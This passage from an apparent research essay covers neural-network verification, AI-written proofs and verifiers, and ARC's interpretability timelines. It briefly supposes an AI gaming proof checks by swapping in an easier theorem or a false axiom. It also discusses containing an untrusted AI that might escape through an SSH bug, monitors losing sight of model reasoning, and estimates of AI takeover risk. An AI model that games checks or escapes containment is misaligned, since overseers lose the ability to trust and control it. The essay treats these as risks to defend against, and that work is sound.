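Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, record "conflicts", which are combinations of unit signs that cannot contain a counterexample. Once the verifier has ruled out a combination over a large region, it can skip it in any smaller region inside. Reusing conflicts this way cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds in searches for the largest change to an image that a network could withstand. On certificates for a controller that docks a spacecraft, it cut the average from 84 to 44 seconds, because the verifier could reuse the conflicts from each box of inputs in the smaller boxes cut from it.

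None of this carries over to changed weights. The three final cases for the original two-unit network contained no counterexamples, so a verifier that reused those conclusions for w = 1.6 would skip every case and report a false proof.

Proof sharing reuses bounds from the middle of a network. The verifier computes a box of values that contains everything one region of inputs can produce at some layer, then widens the box as much as it can while still proving that the remaining layers give the right answer. If another region's values at that layer fall inside the box, the verifier can stop there. In a seven-layer network with a box after layer three, each match saves four-sevenths of the work. If 80 per cent of regions match, the total work falls by about 46 per cent, before counting the time spent building and checking boxes.

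Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, measured how often proof sharing works, using 750,000 queries for each network. With boxes at fixed layers, sharing made verification anywhere from 1.9 times as fast to 14 per cent slower. It often worked well on networks with certified training, but on conventionally trained classifiers for CIFAR-10 pictures, no region matched a box. Sharing usually fails because different regions leave different units undecided, so a box wide enough to hold all the regions leaves too many units undecided for a proof. In the CIFAR-10 classifiers, however, most units in the early layers were decided for nearly every region, but the units' ranges of values apparently differed too much between regions for one box to hold them. The paper's tool, FastCert, first tries 200 sample queries per image and turns sharing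 off where it would not help. This reduced the average slowdown in the unfavourable cases from 10.1 to 1.6 per cent.

| Method | What it reuses | Weight change it tolerates | Speed compared with no reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVAN (Ugare and colleagues) | case splits | any, but the benefit mostly disappears between 2 and 10% | 1.25–4.4 times on rounded image classifiers |
| Learned conflicts (Elsaleh and colleagues) | combinations already ruled out | none | 1.35 and 1.92 times |
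| Proof sharing at fixed layers (Das and colleagues) | boxes of intermediate values | none after the layer with the box | 0.86–1.91 times |

A box stays valid if only the layers before it change, because the proof concerns only the layers after it. It resembles a contract between two modules. But a typical update changes weights throughout the network. Earlier researchers adapted such boxes to rounded copies of a network, where the weights differ only slightly.

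### Proving a range of weights

Another remedy is to decide in advance which updates to allow. In the two-unit network, a single proof can cover every w from 1 to 1.5, since 1 + w is then at most 2.5. Developers could retrain w within that range as often as they liked without a new proof.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, compute such a region for all the weights together. If training moves the weights outside it, their method moves them back inside. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the new training data or the training procedure. In their tests, the method matched or beat the usual methods for stopping a network from forgetting earlier tasks, and those methods come with no guarantee.

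*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the idea to networks that choose actions. Its basic bounds loosen as networks get deeper, which shrinks the region it can certify. Tighter bounding methods help but take more computation. Even with tighter bounds, the weights needed for a new task may lie outside the region, and developers then have to give up either the improvement or the old guarantee.

### How much AI changes during a project

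Speeding up a proof by a factor of two or four may matter little if the surrounding technology changes much faster. One measure of that pace comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. METR times skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the agent is predicted to have a 50 per cent chance of completing. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent runs.

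Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

If that trend continued for t months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6). Both columns of the table are projections that assume the rates stay constant.

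| Length of project | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3 times |
| 3 years | 1,000 times | 35 times |

A one-year verification project would thus span about a tenfold increase, and a three-year project ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase. The three-year figure is very sensitive to the doubling time. If the doubling time were 10 per cent longer or shorter, the increase would be about 550-fold or 2,200-fold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

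Equal proportional increases in task length may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So "a thousandfold" refers to the length of tasks, not to a thousandfold rise in ability.

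A more basic objection is that test tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates that extend METR's chart using other benchmark scores. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A constant gap wouldn't affect the lead-time arithmetic, because a horizon 33 times shorter can still double every 3.6 months. But Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the estimates did, which would mean that AI changes less during a project.

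Even if the trend holds, a thousandfold longer horizon doesn't make a given module a thousand times harder to verify. An aircraft controller with five inputs, for example, will still have five inputs. But the arithmetic suggests that the large model around a module, or the one in which researchers found a circuit, could be obsolete long before a three-year project ends. How much harm that does depends on what happens to the module itself.

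### When developers retrain the module

Retraining a small controller is now only a minor problem for verification. The leading verifier solves most ACAS Xu problems within seconds, so engineers can rerun the proofs after each update instead of adapting the old ones. The specification usually stays the same because it describes the aircraft and the advice they should receive, not the network's weights.

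Retraining does more damage when a guarantee depends on research into one particular network. Wu and colleagues' explanation fitted only 55 of their 100 permutation networks, even though the task was always the same. Some proof strategies, such as the max-of-K ones, do carry over between training runs. But researchers who have spent months tracing a circuit in a language model have to check whether the next version contains it at all. Miao and colleagues learned their perception contract from examples of one system's behaviour, so a new vision network would need a new contract.

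This is also a reason to doubt that incremental verification will help most where it is most needed. It shortens the computer search, but much of the work of proving a guarantee for part of a large model is finding the part and deciding what to prove about it.

### When the architecture changes

A new architecture can make the method itself unusable. IVAN needs the old and new networks to have the same arrangement of ReLU units, because its list of cases refers to individual units. Compact proofs are tied even more closely to one design, because people write the mathematical argument by hand. Bound propagation adapts better, but someone has to work out bounds for each new kind of operation.

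Architectures, however, last much longer than 3.6 months. The transformer dates from 2017, the same year as Reluplex, and most language models still use some form of it. This stability gives researchers time, but the transformer's operations are still hard to bound, and after nine years the best verifier still fails on many problems involving tiny vision transformers.

### When a general model takes over

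Replacing a modular system with a single network is worse for verification than retraining a module or changing its architecture, because it leaves no module to verify. In machine translation, for example, a single network replaced the old pipelines, and the checks between their steps disappeared.

The evidence is uneven, though. There seems to be no systematic count of how often general models displace small ones that could have been verified, and the known cases mostly involve language, where broad knowledge helps with nearly every task. A small guard that recognises medical questions is at risk of being displaced because a general model can judge the same questions with more context, and the guard already relies on a language model to read them.

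Other jobs favour small modules. A model with billions of parameters could not replace the ACAS Xu networks, because certified aircraft hardware has too little memory to run it. Its broad knowledge would also add little to a calculation based on distance, angles and speeds. A linear probe needs only a few thousand multiplications on top of a model that is already running, far fewer than a second large model would need.

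ACAS Xu also shows that a fixed module gets easier to check as tools improve. The networks stayed the same, and in 2026 PyRAT was able to disprove a property that Reluplex could not settle in 2017. However, the networks are a research benchmark, so they don't show that companies will keep verified neural controllers unchanged in service for years.

### Keeping the module fixed

The best reply to worries about fast progress is that a developer can freeze a verified module and let everything else change. In the car example, a large planning network could improve every month while the same small controller and braking rule stop the car near obstacles. The proofs about the controller and rule would remain valid because their weights and code had not changed.

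A verified result carries over only if the module is the same. A developer who has the weights can detect any change by comparing digital fingerprints of the file. For weights that a supplier keeps secret, *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) offers a cryptographic proof that an update stayed within declared limits. For GPT-2, producing the proof took about six minutes and checking it took about a hundredth of a second. The proof limits how far the weights can have moved, but it doesn't directly establish how the model behaves. Moving an unchanged file to a different chip can also alter the rounding in its calculations, so the verified result needs enough margin to cover that.

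For a verified result to survive, the module's inputs must also keep their meaning. A speed in metres per second means the same thing whichever network plans the route, but the meaning of a sentence embedding depends on the model that produced it. If a developer replaced Sentence-BERT with a better language model, the verified boxes in a safeNLP guard would no longer correspond to the same sentences, even if the guard's weights stayed the same. A linear probe has the same problem whenever the developer retrains the model it reads. Freezing the probe keeps its arithmetic unchanged, but the original reason for trusting it no longer holds.

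Other assumptions in the contract can fail as the system improves. The car's guarantee assumes a speed of at most 20 metres per second, from which it can stop within 25 metres. If a better planner drives at 25 metres per second, the stopping distance becomes 25²/(2 × 8), or about 39 metres, and the car cannot stop before reaching an obstacle that comes into view 30 metres away. The guarantee no longer holds, even though the braking module is unchanged. By contrast, a new camera network whose error never exceeds 1 metre would satisfy the old limit of 2 metres, and engineers could install it without changing the other proofs.

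The rest of the system must also be unable to bypass the module. If an update lets the planner send commands directly to the brakes or the engine, the braking rule no longer controls what the car does near obstacles. So engineers have to recheck the connections after each update, even when they don't recheck the module. This is easier for a car with a few control signals than for an AI agent that can write and run its own programs.

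Finally, the developer has to accept a frozen module's limits. A planner that could handle 25 metres per second would still have to drive at 20 until someone verified a new braking contract. Extending the contract for a controller this small might take days, mostly spent on brake tests and sensor measurements. The developer would have a much stronger incentive to remove a guard whose specification took years of research.

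## Can AI do the verifying itself?

Much of the time it takes to produce a guarantee goes into human work, such as writing the verifier, searching for the explanation behind a compact proof, and turning a vague requirement into a formula. If AI could do all this, a team might verify a new guard in days instead of years. AI can already write large proofs about ordinary software. Proofs about neural networks are harder, although an AI-written verifier came second in the 2026 competition.

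### Proofs from an untrusted author

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is a program for writing proofs that a computer can check. The user states a theorem in a formal language and supplies a proof. A small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from a few fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step fails. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) lists the core of an operating system, a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols among the systems people have verified with such tools. But even engineers who work on aircraft and medical devices rarely use proof assistants, because writing the proofs has been slow and has required specialists.

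The two-unit network that illustrated branch and bound shows how an AI can help. The theorem would be that, for all real numbers x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1,

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 2.5.

If an AI submits a proof that leaves out the case where x₁ + x₂ is negative, the kernel rejects it and the AI tries again, having wasted only computing time. A proof, like a solution to a 3-SAT puzzle, can be very hard to find but easy to check. The AI can therefore be careless, or even hostile, without making the result less reliable. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes a slogan to this effect, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", from ARIA, a British research funding agency.

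People still have to trust the kernel and the statement of the theorem. Kernels are small, and several teams can write their own. The Lean project (2026) points out that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. The statement also needs protection, because an AI could quietly replace it with an easier one, or add a false axiom such as 0 = 1, which would let it prove anything. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate directory, then using SafeVerify and Comparator to check that the finished proofs match them.

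A recent example shows how little of a proof people may have to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how teams of agents running its model Claude wrote a proof of the theorem in Lean. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of their work. They succeeded after moving to a platform that records which theorems depend on which, so that each agent could see what to prove next. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days*, the result has 13 million lines. The mathematician Buzzard, who had funding to do the same job by hand, asked an agent to list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It found about 100, which defined a harmless shortcut. The theorem itself takes one line to state: aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2.

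### No crashes in 123 libraries

Software rarely has such a short specification, but some useful properties can be stated almost as briefly. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Two of the researchers, Gross and Agrawal, had earlier worked on compact proofs about neural networks.

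The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026). Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test is a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Someone has therefore already decided how to call the library and which failures count.

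That makes a fuzz test easy to turn into a specification. "None of the inputs we tried made this program crash" becomes "no input makes this program crash". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for each of 239 tests and every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs under that limit has more than 150 million digits.

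A proof can cover so many inputs because programs repeat themselves. Suppose a loop reads an input of n bytes, and i is the position of the next byte. The loop continues while i is less than n and adds 1 to i each time. Then i is never greater than n:

- At the start, i is 0.
- Each time the loop runs, i is less than n, so the program reads a byte that exists, and i + 1 is at most n.

An invariant is a condition that stays true throughout a loop. This one rules out reading past the end of the input, whether the input has ten bytes or 60 million. The length of the proof depends on the program, not on the number of inputs.

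The proofs are still enormous. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts their total length at about 180 million lines of Rocq. That includes around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction.

Trying to prove that programs could not crash also exposed bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, where certain inputs made the program write beyond the memory set aside for them.

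### What the proofs leave out

A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy the no-crash specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers errors of this kind, where a program breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

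A stronger proof needs a specification of the right answer. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, agrees with RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. Most software has no such document describing what it should do.

The proofs also depend on mathematical models of the computer and operating system. Claude worked on code compiled for RISC-V processors, whose instruction set is simpler to model than that of the x86 processors in many laptops and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof of a complete Linux program, including its built-in standard library, running on a 64-bit x86 processor. Leip believes it is the first such proof published. AI models did part of the work under expert guidance.

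Both projects verified compiled machine code instead of the source code people write. As Leip explains, a proof about source code also relies on the compiler, which may have bugs. A proof about the compiled program doesn't, and such proofs can cover programs written in many languages. But compiling the same source for another type of processor produces different instructions, so the old proof no longer applies. Retraining a network causes the same problem. In both cases, the problem is less serious if an AI can write a new proof quickly.

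### The code around a network

Some of this work could help verified modules straight away, because most of the parts around them are ordinary code. A proof about the car's braking controller is useless if the planner can send commands directly to the brakes. Whether it can depends on the software that passes messages between these parts. Engineers could specify the requirement for that software fairly briefly: every brake command has to go through the braking controller.

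*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes a project of this kind called Keystone, at Imperial College London and EPFL. Its researchers plan to build the software that serves language models to users, with machine-checked proofs of its main properties. One such property is that no customer can see another's data, even when their queries run on the same graphics processor. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and suggests that coding agents could make it affordable for infrastructure that was previously too expensive to verify.

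This would also help people who want to contain an AI they don't trust. In *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, a researcher in that field asks for help making sure that SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, "isn't broken". If an AI could escape through a bug in SSH, securing the network itself would not contain it.

But proofs about the surrounding code don't show that the network behaves well, and a verified server can still deliver a harmful answer. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, welcomes verified software but objects to treating it as a substitute for AI safety work. It also argues that building verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. The objection about competitiveness doesn't apply to proving that a guard can't be bypassed, since the general model stays in place.

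### From code to weights

Networks are easier to model mathematically than software. The rules of an x86 processor are long and complicated, but a ReLU network only multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. A model of these operations fits on a page, and a simple program can copy the weights into a proof assistant. Rounding complicates the model, but it is still far simpler than a model of an operating system.

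Weights lack the structure that keeps proofs about code manageable. A programmer has a reason for making a loop stop at the end of the input, and that reason leads directly to the invariant. Code is also divided into functions, so a verifier can prove a fact about a function once and reuse it wherever the function appears. In an ACAS Xu network, each of the 300 units has its own weights, and nobody designed any unit for a particular purpose. Without some pattern to exploit, an AI would have to go through the cases much as branch and bound does.

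Trained networks do sometimes contain invariants. ARC found one in its 432-parameter network, where P + Q equals the largest number so far at every step. If the weights were exact, the proof would be as short as the one for the loop. After a new number x arrives, the sum becomes

(P + Q) + ReLU(x − (P + Q)),

which is the larger of P + Q and x. In the real network, small stray weights make the invariant only approximate, so a proof has to bound the error at every step. An AI that was good at finding invariants in code might have found this one quickly. It would then have run into the same small weights as ARC's researchers.

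AI could speed up the search for an explanation without removing the noise that makes proofs about networks long. Using an AI's help is also safer with some methods than with others, because only some of them catch the AI's mistakes.

| Method | What an AI could contribute | What would catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound | a faster verifier, or better choices of which unit to split | a small program that checks a proof certificate |
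| Compact proof | the explanation, the program and the mathematical argument | a proof assistant, which can check the argument |
| Mechanistic estimate | the explanation | comparison with sample runs, if the failure is common enough |
| Circuit | the list of components | a verifier that compares the circuit with the network over a region |
| Replacement code | the program | a proof that the program meets its specification |

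Compact proofs suit untrusted AI unusually well, because a wrong explanation only lowers the accuracy the program can prove and never makes the guarantee false. The weak point is the handwritten argument that the program never overstates accuracy, but this is a claim about ordinary code, and AI can now help prove such claims. People wrote the max-of-K proof strategies by hand, but an AI could try thousands, and the program would score each one automatically.

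Mechanistic estimates are much riskier to delegate. If an AI's explanation overlooked a connection, no kernel would reject it. For failures too rare to sample, people would have to trust the explanation or find another way to check it.

### An AI-written verifier

AI can already help build a competitive network verifier. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck solved only 56 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN, which draws on years of research at several universities.

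Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques. It propagates bounds, tunes the slopes of the lines below each ReLU as α,β-CROWN does, and encloses a network's possible values in several kinds of geometric shape that fit more tightly than boxes. Its developers call its branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors "maybe new". They already had plenty of experience. They also entered nnenum, an older verifier, which came eleventh.

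The gap between the two tools exaggerates the AI's contribution, because nnenum entered only 12 of the 24 regular benchmarks, which limited it to half the possible points, and ran on ordinary processors while Vibecheck used a graphics processor. But AI also makes wide coverage practical, since supporting another type of layer or file format is tedious work that a small university team may never get round to. Verifiers would need the same kind of work whenever a new architecture introduced an operation they couldn't bound.

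In the library study, proofs written by an untrusted AI could be relied on because a trusted kernel checked them. With Vibecheck, the AI wrote the program that decides whether a property holds. The organisers could check its counterexamples by running the network, but they had no comparable check for its proofs. Vibecheck received no penalties, which is reassuring but doesn't establish that every proof was correct.

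ACT, another entrant, looks for mistakes by running the network on sample inputs and checking that each neuron's value lies within the bounds the verifier computed. A single value outside those bounds means the verifier has a bug. This test is easy to add to any verifier, including one written by AI, but it can miss bugs that affect only unusual inputs.

Proof certificates would solve the problem properly. If Vibecheck had to output a certificate for each property, people would need to trust only the checker, however Vibecheck was written. Their length is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits for its hardest ACAS Xu property. If each resulting case took ten lines to justify, the certificates would run to about 15 million lines, a twelfth of what Claude wrote for the libraries. A verifier could produce them automatically, so the AI would need to write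 that verifier and perhaps prove the checker correct.

### When AI writes the specification

As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in the specification matter more. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked a model to formalise one of Anthropic's software packages in Lean, which led to 16 proposed fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way to find bugs, but they argue that it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct. A checked proof shows that the formal model meets the specification, but in a fully automated run the AI writes both.

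Keles (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Keles is optimistic about formal verification, but says that people mean many different things by "formally verified", and that the phrase doesn't inspire much confidence in a system.

In the earlier example of the two-unit network, an AI might swap the limits by mistake and write the condition on the first input as 1 ≤ x₁ ≤ −1. No number satisfies this condition, so the theorem applies to no inputs, and the kernel accepts a one-step proof. It would accept the same proof for the retrained network with w = 1.6, whose output reaches 2.6.

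Engineers can catch this kind of mistake automatically by requiring an example of an input that meets the conditions, and by damaging the network on purpose to check that the proof then fails. But neither check would catch a mistake in the units. Suppose the car's braking controller reads speed in kilometres per hour, and the AI writes the controller's contract for speeds "up to 20", meaning metres per second. The proof would then cover speeds only up to 20 kilometres per hour, or 5.6 metres per second, when the car may travel at 20 metres per second, and someone who knows the car would have to spot the error.

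The evidence that AI can write correct specifications is fairly encouraging for small programs. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a set of programming problems in Lean. Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8 per cent of them. A stricter automatic test checks whether the AI's specification is equivalent to a reference version. Some of the reference versions contained mistakes, but where they were correct, Claude passed on 81.3 per cent of the problems. When given a correct specification, Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the specification in 87.5 per cent of cases.

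Comparing specifications in this way is also a possible remedy. Two people, or a person and an AI, can write the same requirement independently and ask for a proof that the two versions agree. If they don't, an input where they differ shows what to discuss. This works less well with two copies of the same AI, because both may misunderstand the requirement in the same way.

Other projects make specifications easier for people to review. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found that writing the trusted definitions and theorem statements was harder than getting the proofs. The company's researchers put each formal theorem beside the English version from their paper, which made errors easier to see. The work also showed that the paper had claimed a slightly stronger privacy property than one of its protocols has. gasstationmanager has set up a registry where human experts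 can sign off on specifications while programs check the proofs.

Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes Solidus, a compiler whose code was written entirely by AI and not read by any human. It compiles Solidity, a language for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. Solidity had no formal definition to verify the compiler against, so the project had to create one. Paradigm expects that definition to contain gaps and has set public challenges to find them.

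These remedies suit a small controller, whose specification is a few ranges that an engineer can read in minutes. The library study went further by reusing tests that people had written before the AI was involved. A chatbot guard has no such starting point. An AI could generate far more rewordings of dangerous requests than the designers of safeNLP did, and fit better regions around them. But a reviewer looking at limits on 30 numbers from Sentence-BERT couldn't tell whether those limits describe the requests the guard should catch.

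## What still has to be developed, and can it be done in time?

Even with AI to write proofs and verifiers, much of this research is unfinished. Whether researchers can complete it in time depends on which event sets the deadline.

### Three possible deadlines

One deadline is the point at which developers start relying on small modules to guard systems that could do serious harm, and for some guards it has already passed. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A proof about such a monitor would come late but still be useful, because developers can replace or improve a guard at any time.

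Another deadline is the point at which AI does most of the research that produces new AI. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, says the leading companies believe they could be close to that point. The signatories see a real risk that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The models around a verified module might change even faster than METR's recent doubling time implies, so engineers would need to have the module's contracts ready beforehand or renew them as fast as the models change.

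A third possibility is that people lose the ability to tell, from what an AI does, whether it is behaving well. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that even optimists about monitoring and control expect these methods to fail once people who have only untrusted advice cannot recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will be. Lindsey describes signs that inspection is getting harder. Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

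The loss of human judgement would hardly affect the car's braking controller, because its specification is stated in metres and seconds. It would badly affect a chatbot guard, because people decide which requests count as harmful when they write the guard's specification, label its training examples and test it.

### Six milestones

Only ARC has set itself definite tests of success, for understanding small networks and for estimating their behaviour. The other tests in this table are suggestions based on where current methods fail.

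| What is missing | A test of success | Who works on it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications worth proving | two teams write the same requirement separately, a proof shows that the versions agree, and outsiders find no harmful case that both allow | the designers of safeNLP; gasstationmanager, with a registry of reviewed specifications |
| Routine full accounts of networks with a few hundred parameters | on newly trained networks, estimates from the weights match sampling for the same computation | ARC |
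| Estimates for larger trained networks | the same, including for failures too rare to sample | ARC; entrants in its contest with AIcrowd |
| Training that yields separable parts | a verifier limits how much the rest of the network can affect the part, for every allowed input | Gao and colleagues; Cloud, Shilov, Roland and their colleagues |
| Proofs that update with the weights | renewing the proof takes less time than the retraining did | Ugare and colleagues; Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling |
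| Contracts for learned perception | the contract holds at its stated rate in places and weather that nobody used to write it | Păsăreanu, Watson, Miao and their colleagues |

Every other milestone depends on having a specification worth proving, and progress on specifications is the hardest to measure. For a guard, one useful measure would be the share of new dangerous requests that fall inside a verified region. If people who had no part in the design collected 1,000 such requests and 400 fell inside, the proof would cover 40 per cent of them, and only ordinary testing would support the guard on the other 60 per cent.

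Christiano says that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone for ARC, and doubts that any other approach to interpretability can explain them either. One reader who replied to *Returning to ARC* claims to have done it with a private tool called ATLAS. According to an AI-written summary, the 432-parameter network errs only when two numbers adjacent in rank are too close for it to separate. The tool's figure for the network's accuracy, 0.953019, exactly matches the sampled figure.

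That perfect match is a reason for doubt. A sampled accuracy contains some random error, about 0.000007 even after a billion runs, so a correct calculation from the weights should differ from it slightly. Agreement to the last digit suggests that both figures came from the same runs. Researchers could still learn something about the network by sorting a sample's errors by cause, but the goal of ARC's challenge is an estimate that makes the sample unnecessary.

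Explaining a network also has to become routine, because an explanation that fits one network may not fit the next, as the permutation networks showed. A fair test would use networks trained after the method was finished and would not allow months of human study for each one.

In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan for larger networks, a developer first builds a detector, perhaps from several language models, that judges whether an output is catastrophic. Training then searches for inputs that set off the detector and adjusts the model to set it off less often. If catastrophes are too rare to sample, training needs an estimate of their probability, calculated from the weights. A model smarter than the detector could still fool it, and ARC needs a separate solution for that.

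Another reader suggested chess programs as a step between toy networks and language models. Christiano expects a chess network to be about as hard to explain as a language model, but the test would be unusually clear. Given a position and two programs, it should be possible to use the explanations to predict how often each program wins, with less computation than playing the games. If a program stopped trying to win in certain situations, its estimated chance of winning would drop there, even though the calculation would not explicitly represent that it had stopped trying.

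Christiano would similarly ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident involving a powerful AI. The estimate should rise sharply when the AI starts trying to take over. Christiano concedes that the estimate would miss a takeover that investigators could not detect.

A more basic difficulty is that researchers have not agreed on what counts as a separable part. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) set out to describe how circuits compete during training, but concluded that defining a circuit is the harder problem, because the predictions change with the definition. A test based on bounds avoids some of this disagreement. For example, Gao and colleagues' circuit for quotation marks would pass if a verifier could bound the effect of its 32 unused connections on every text up to a given length.

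Small controllers already meet the milestone for updating proofs, because engineers can rerun their proofs in seconds. Parts of large models can't meet it until training produces parts whose boundaries stay the same after an update.

Testing a perception contract requires varied conditions more than many images. By the rule of three, showing that a contract fails at most once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. Taking 3,000 frames from one sunny drive is closer to running a single test. Miao and colleagues' contract failed on nearly 9 per cent of new data, which is nearly 90 times that one-in-1,000 rate.

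### What became of Safeguarded AI

Most of these groups work separately. ARIA, the British funding agency, tried to support the whole chain through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme set up by David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would allow another AI's actions only if they came with a proof, or a proved limit on the risk. Experts and AI would together write the world model and safety specification for a particular use, such as running an electricity grid.

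In 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a new organisation that would develop specialised AI for this job, since general-purpose models were learning to write formal proofs anyway. The programme now concentrates on tools that let people write and review specifications and check proofs from any AI. This should help with specifications and with the ordinary code around a network, but it does much less for proofs about the network itself.

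### Christiano's case for starting now

Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. "Break down" means that nobody can use them to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over. The figure is close to Christiano's overall estimate of the risk of an AI takeover, but partly by coincidence. An AI could take over even if the methods work, because developers could apply them badly. The methods could also break down without a takeover, if researchers found new ones or governments agreed not to build AI that nobody could control.

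One reader objected that existing methods don't align even today's models. The reader argued that most of what companies call alignment is more reinforcement learning on tasks vaguely associated with good behaviour, and that the recent wave of cybersecurity incidents affected every developer's models at about the same rate, however much the developer had invested in alignment. Christiano replied that current models do not yet test the limits of existing methods, and that developers could apply those methods much harder. Christiano considers this one of the main arguments against a project like ARC's, since better use of existing methods might prevent more takeovers than a new method would.

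If the methods break down, people could try to delay more powerful AI while they look for another approach. Christiano expects such a delay to last months or years, not decades. A four-year delay would be very challenging even after dramatic evidence of danger, and Christiano thinks it less likely than not.

The last estimate is that ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. There are three such goals:

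- finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently
- making this work for models trained on real-world data, by separating what a model has learned about the world from how its own machinery behaves
- using the explanations to answer questions that sampling cannot, such as how a model will behave in conditions unlike its training

The 10 per cent refers to success with very large models, and a full account of a 432-parameter network would be an early step towards that. If ARC's success were independent of whether existing methods fail, there would be only a 2 to 3 per cent chance that existing methods fail and ARC's are ready to replace them.

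Christiano says ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of AI takeover from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent, a modest benefit that he still considers exceptional for one small organisation. If the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

Christiano has since become more worried about timing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. ARC might need about the same 6 to 12 months just to discover that its plan doesn't work. If the fast scenario is right, the research has little chance of finishing without a pause.

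### Leaving the work to later AI

Perhaps researchers should wait rather than spend years on work that AI may soon make much easier. Claude has written 180 million lines of proof about ordinary software, and Vibecheck's developers built a leading verifier in two months with AI help. A later model might take an afternoon to explain a network that several people failed to explain in 2026.

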